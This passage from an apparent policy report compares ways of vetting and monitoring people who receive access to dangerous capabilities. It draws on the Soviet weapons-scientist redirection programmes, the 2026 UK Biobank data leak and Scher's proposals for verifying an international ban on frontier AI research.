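The science centres learned much more about their projects than about their scientists. When American officials reviewed the multi-satellite rocket for possible weapons uses, they did not need to know anything about its designers. Such a review works equally well whether or not the applicant is honest, as long as the team then does the research it proposed.

The centres monitored the work they paid for. According to GAO, institutes sent financial reports every quarter, and the centres checked them before paying each scientist. During their one-day visits, centre staff looked at prototypes, experimental results and timesheets. The Kyiv centre once caught a scientist who had charged for time he spent in hospital, and he paid the money back. On some defence audits, a technical expert also compared the hours a scientist claimed with his logbooks and results.

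How much the 20 to 35 days' notice weakened each visit depends on what the visitors wanted to see. A month is plenty of time to fill in missing timesheets or call back an absent scientist, but seldom enough to produce a year's experimental results. Notice also makes repeated visits less useful, because a team that knows the dates can be at work on the project every time. If a team neglected its project on half of all working days, one surprise visit would have an even chance of catching it, and three would have a seven in eight chance.

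Russia would probably not have accepted surprise visits to institutes that also did secret defence work. The centres partly made up for this through informal contact with the scientists about once a week. Each US-funded project also had a Western collaborator, who often knew the field well and had reason to notice if nobody was doing the research.

Most of the monitors were Russian or Ukrainian, and the State Department said the majority had been Soviet weapons scientists. They could presumably recognise poor work or an invented career more easily than an American accountant could, but they may also have been slower to report a former colleague.

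At best, monitoring a project can establish that the grant did not pay for weapons research and that a part-time scientist spent his paid days on something harmless. That achieves part of a redirection programme's aim, whoever the scientist is. Monitoring cannot show what he does on his other days, or whether he ever worked on a weapon.

### Sampling the claims

The Kyiv centre's yearly interviews with some IPP participants were a small step towards checking their declarations. GAO's account does not make clear whether the centre chose them at random. This matters because if an institute's director suggests whom to interview, the results describe only the people the director wants visitors to meet.

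A programme can estimate how common false claims are by checking a random sample of participants. Suppose the Energy Department had drawn 400 names at random from the 16,770 people it said it had engaged, and had managed to establish each person's true background. If half of the 400 had weapons experience, the share in the whole programme would very likely be between 45% and 55%. This precision depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the programme. The department could have settled its dispute with GAO by investigating about one participant in 40.

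It could also have compared the 400 true backgrounds with what those people had declared, to estimate how often real experts stayed silent and how often other people exaggerated. It could then have used those estimates to interpret the other declarations. The sample would have to include people who declared nothing, and a centre that only confirms declared experience would never interview them.

The department would still not know which of the other 16,370 people were weapons scientists. Sampling is also a poor way to find rare cases. If one person in 1,000 is a misuser, a sample of 400 has about a two in three chance of containing none. Finding none would show only that the rate is probably below about one in 130.

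Sampling can deter false claims, but it deters certifiers more than individuals. If a programme investigates 5% of claims, a scientist who makes one false claim has a 5% chance of being investigated. A director who certifies 40 false claims has an 87% chance that at least one will be investigated. Even if investigators recognise only half of the false claims they examine, they have a 64% chance of catching the director. This works only if the institute loses something when a single false claim is exposed.

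The investigators also need better evidence than the original declaration, and a participant may simply repeat the same story in an interview. An interviewer can ask technical questions that an impostor could not answer, but secrecy rules may stop a real weapons scientist from answering them too. When the department's intelligence office began reviewing participants in 2008, it looked at every name. The department might have learned more about the programme as a whole from a much deeper investigation of a few hundred.

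### Watching conduct after admission

An access programme can record what people do, make them renew their approval and withdraw it if they break the rules. Inoue (2026) argues in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures* that oversight should continue after admission and that institutions should answer for what happens to the data. The article draws on a recent failure at UK Biobank, a British charity that gives researchers access to health data from 500,000 volunteers. Nobody can build a weapon from these data, but the charity, like a programme that shares dangerous capabilities, has to decide which distant strangers to trust.

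In April 2026, an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace. The charity's oversight committee report (UK Biobank, 2026) describes three listings that offered volunteers' records with names and contact details removed. In two of the cases, the lead researcher at a Chinese hospital said that someone not registered on the project had used a registered colleague's account. The charity had vetted the account's owner but not the person who used it. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on how AI models should handle dangerous biology questions, lists shared credentials, uneven supervision by institutions and the difficulty of verifying intent among the obstacles to giving verified researchers wider access.

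The charity's rules prohibited researchers from taking individual records off its platform, but researchers needed to export their results, and nobody checked whether those files contained volunteers' records. The platform had archived logs going back to mid-2024, but the charity began examining them only after the tip. Logs can help identify a thief afterwards, but they can prevent a theft only if someone is watching them.

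Analysts traced the data to particular projects, partly from coded identifiers in the sellers' screenshots. In the third case, the evidence conflicted. A screenshot pointed to a project at a Beijing hospital, but the dataset had gone to a different project, led from Shanghai. UK Biobank banned the Beijing hospital and its partner anyway, and said it might reconsider when the investigation ended.

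Logging also reduces privacy. Scientists may not want a data provider or an AI company to see their unpublished ideas, and some may avoid unpopular topics if they know someone is watching. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) reply in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that software can flag suspicious activity, such as a sudden surge in downloads or a login from an unexpected country, without reading the content. This is a good answer for stolen accounts and bulk copying, but it is less convincing when a colleague in the same building borrows an account, or when misuse looks like ordinary research until someone reads it. A scientist's pattern of activity can also be revealing even if nobody reads the content.

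False alarms are another problem because providers often lack good records of normal use. A doctoral student may download as much as a thief in the week before a deadline. Providers should therefore question flagged users before suspending them.

Programmes can rely less on watching people if they limit what anyone can take away. In a "trusted research environment", researchers send their analysis to the data, and only checked results leave. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend this for especially sensitive pathogen data. This reduces opportunity in the risk formula, so a mistake about willingness does less damage. UK Biobank has decided to check everything that leaves its platform, probably by hand at first, with an automated system planned for early 2027. Checking by hand is slow and expensive at that scale, and nobody has yet shown that such environments can handle very large AI training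 runs.

Withdrawing access works best when the user has to keep returning to the provider, as with an AI account that the company can close in seconds. A provider can't recall a file that someone has already downloaded. Until 2024, UK Biobank let researchers download most data if they promised to delete it when their projects ended. It now plans to ask researchers to confirm the deletions and to audit some of them, but an auditor can't prove that no copy exists.

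Withdrawing access can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. In *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons*, Murray (2026) announced that UK Biobank had paused access for all researchers at the government's request. Almost seven months later, Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported that the charity would reopen in stages and more fully review researchers' and institutions' identities, credentials and ability to manage data. UK Biobank was returning to stricter vetting because its controls on conduct had failed.

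### Certifiers with something to lose

UK Biobank makes institutions sign a contract, and it punished whole hospitals for what one person had done. It set out to close every project at two of them, including those unrelated to the sale. This is harsh on the colleagues, but it gives other hospitals a strong reason to supervise their staff.

The Russian government had much less to lose when it certified its own scientists. If it passed off an ordinary engineer as a weapons expert, the US was unlikely to find out. Even if the US did, it could punish Russia only by cutting off the scientists it was trying to reach. UK Biobank can manage without any particular hospital, so its threat to cut one off is credible.

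Suppose a certifier gains G by vouching for an unsuitable person, has a chance d of being found out, and would then lose L. It has a financial reason to refuse when

d × L > G

UK Biobank has made the penalty large, but the chance of discovery depended on a stranger's email. If that chance is only one in 1,000, the penalty has to be more than 1,000 times the gain to deter misuse, and few institutions could pay that much. A programme that relies on liability should therefore also spend more on detection.

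Heavy penalties can also make the truth harder to find. The oversight committee relied heavily on the accounts of the institutions it was punishing and had little chance to verify them. A hospital that expects a ban whatever it says has no reason to search hard for other copies of the data. A lighter penalty for prompt and complete reporting would help. Liable certifiers may also become too cautious, because they are penalised for wrongly including people but not for wrongly excluding them. They would probably start by refusing temporary staff and newcomers.

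Independent accreditors have no direct stake in a particular applicant's project. Anthropic accepts the judgement of the bodies that accredit security-testing firms, and these bodies are closer to that kind of independence than a ministry is. But an accreditor that depends on applicants' fees has some reason to be lenient, and concern for its reputation will keep it honest only if someone notices its mistakes.

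Individuals can be held liable as well as institutions. Under the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, chief executives and chief financial officers personally certify their companies' financial reports and face criminal penalties for false statements. An access programme could similarly require executives to certify facts that an employer can know. It would be fair to punish an executive for falsely stating that the company had checked someone's background, but not for failing to predict what that person would do.

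### Finding high-risk AI researchers

A recent proposal would apply many of these checks to AI research. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) asks how governments could verify an international ban on research that leads towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours such a ban. The paper builds on *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which sets out a draft treaty for a coalition led by the US and China. No such treaty is in force.

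Scher calls researchers and organisations "high-risk" if they are relatively likely to do banned research that matters, for example because they might have the necessary expertise and resources, or do permitted work that closely resembles what is banned. OpenAI and Anthropic would qualify. High-risk people and organisations would probably have to declare themselves, and intelligence agencies would look for any that did not. Scher does not set out a procedure for deciding which individuals are high-risk.

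The paper lists 28 possible measures, some of which Scher thinks may prove undesirable. High-risk researchers might have to:

- register their research plans in advance and submit results for review before publication;
- give interviews to inspectors;
- use work devices with monitoring software, perhaps in secure rooms where they cannot bring their own phones.

Their employers might have to keep records for inspectors, let AI software review their code and accept full-time auditors, much as American nuclear power plants have had resident inspectors since 1978. Several employees from different divisions would also regularly sign statements that no banned research was under way, a measure modelled on Sarbanes-Oxley. Scher concedes that a highly competent violator could defeat this measure.

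Most of these measures check work and conduct, so inspectors would not have to judge anyone's character. They would still need proxies to decide whom to monitor. Scher and colleagues show how much the answer depends on the proxy:

| Proxy | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|
| An Amazon lab head's view of whom he would trust to build a leading model | Under 150 |
| Technical staff at leading AI companies, based largely on author lists | 5,000 |
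| Attendance at top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employment at the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
| Basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

The researchers reached the figure of 5,000 by counting 2,708 people credited on six companies' models, then nearly doubling that number to allow for companies that publish too little about their staff, such as Anthropic and xAI. An author list can include people who made small contributions, and it leaves out anyone who learned the same methods without being credited.

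Declarations would also tend to understate expertise, because an AI researcher could avoid interviews and monitoring by seeming ordinary. The incentive in the science centres was the reverse, since Soviet institutes gained money by describing their staff as dangerous. People who continued the research after it became a crime would be the least likely to declare themselves. Scher's speculative estimate is that criminalisation would cut research effort to 1–10% of its previous level.

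The draft treaty cites the Moscow science centre as a precedent for monitoring researchers' employment, but the centre is a weak precedent for this because it could not see scientists' other jobs. It is a better precedent for the draft's idea of offering financial incentives to experts who lose their work because of the ban, which would amount to a redirection programme for AI researchers.

Scher relies mainly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find secret projects. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues also regard whistleblower programmes as simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on the number and loyalty of the people involved. A US financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests similar rewards, with asylum for whistleblowers'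 families.

Scher also proposes research into better lie detectors, arguing that even a weak signal could prompt further investigation. The National Research Council's polygraph calculation showed that acting on such a signal could mean investigating a great many innocent people.

Inspections under the draft treaty would be much faster than at the science centres. A country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, and officials could search vehicles leaving it in the meantime. Hiding a large data centre in a day is much harder than hiding a false timesheet in a month. But the treaty's executive council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and the US and China would be its first members, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspections at short notice with no right of refusal, but no country has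 used this power.

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. Around half of the technical innovations in two well-known models took less computing power to develop than eight high-end AI chips provide. A small group could hide that many chips. AI companies are also automating their own research, and a project that needs only chips and a capable model could escape a system designed to track human experts.

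A government could also use the system for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, as Scher warns. Scher favours automated reviews that pass material to a human only when necessary. This would limit what inspectors read, but a government would still have a list of important scientists and a legal reason to monitor them.

### Matching the check to the programme

A redirection programme can be wrong about many individuals and still succeed if it reaches enough of the right people overall. It should therefore investigate a random sample thoroughly before adding more reviewers to every application. IPP had up to ten stages of review and still could not determine what share of its participants were weapons scientists. Checking the work is also worth the cost, because it stops the programme from mistakenly funding weapons research.

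Monitoring conduct is less useful to such a programme. The scientist already has the dangerous knowledge, so the programme can withdraw only money, and doing so may push him towards the buyers it wanted to keep him away from. Punishing certifiers has the same problem, because excluding a dishonest institute also cuts off support for the scientists who work there.

Access programmes have more power because they control something the user wants. They should put most of their effort into limiting what each person can do or take, watching for misuse, and making employers answer for their staff. This works well for an AI model on the company's own servers but badly for a vial of anthrax or a downloaded file, where one theft may be enough. Programmes that hand these over have to rely more on vetting and in-person supervision. They can use random sampling to find out whether employers do the checks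 they promise, but it is unlikely to find the one dangerous user.

Inspectors under the proposed AI treaty would have to find experts who may not want to be found, as a redirection programme does, and missing a single project could be disastrous. Lists of researchers could help them decide where to look first, but they would have to rely more on finding and monitoring the chips, which doesn't depend on people being truthful about their experience.
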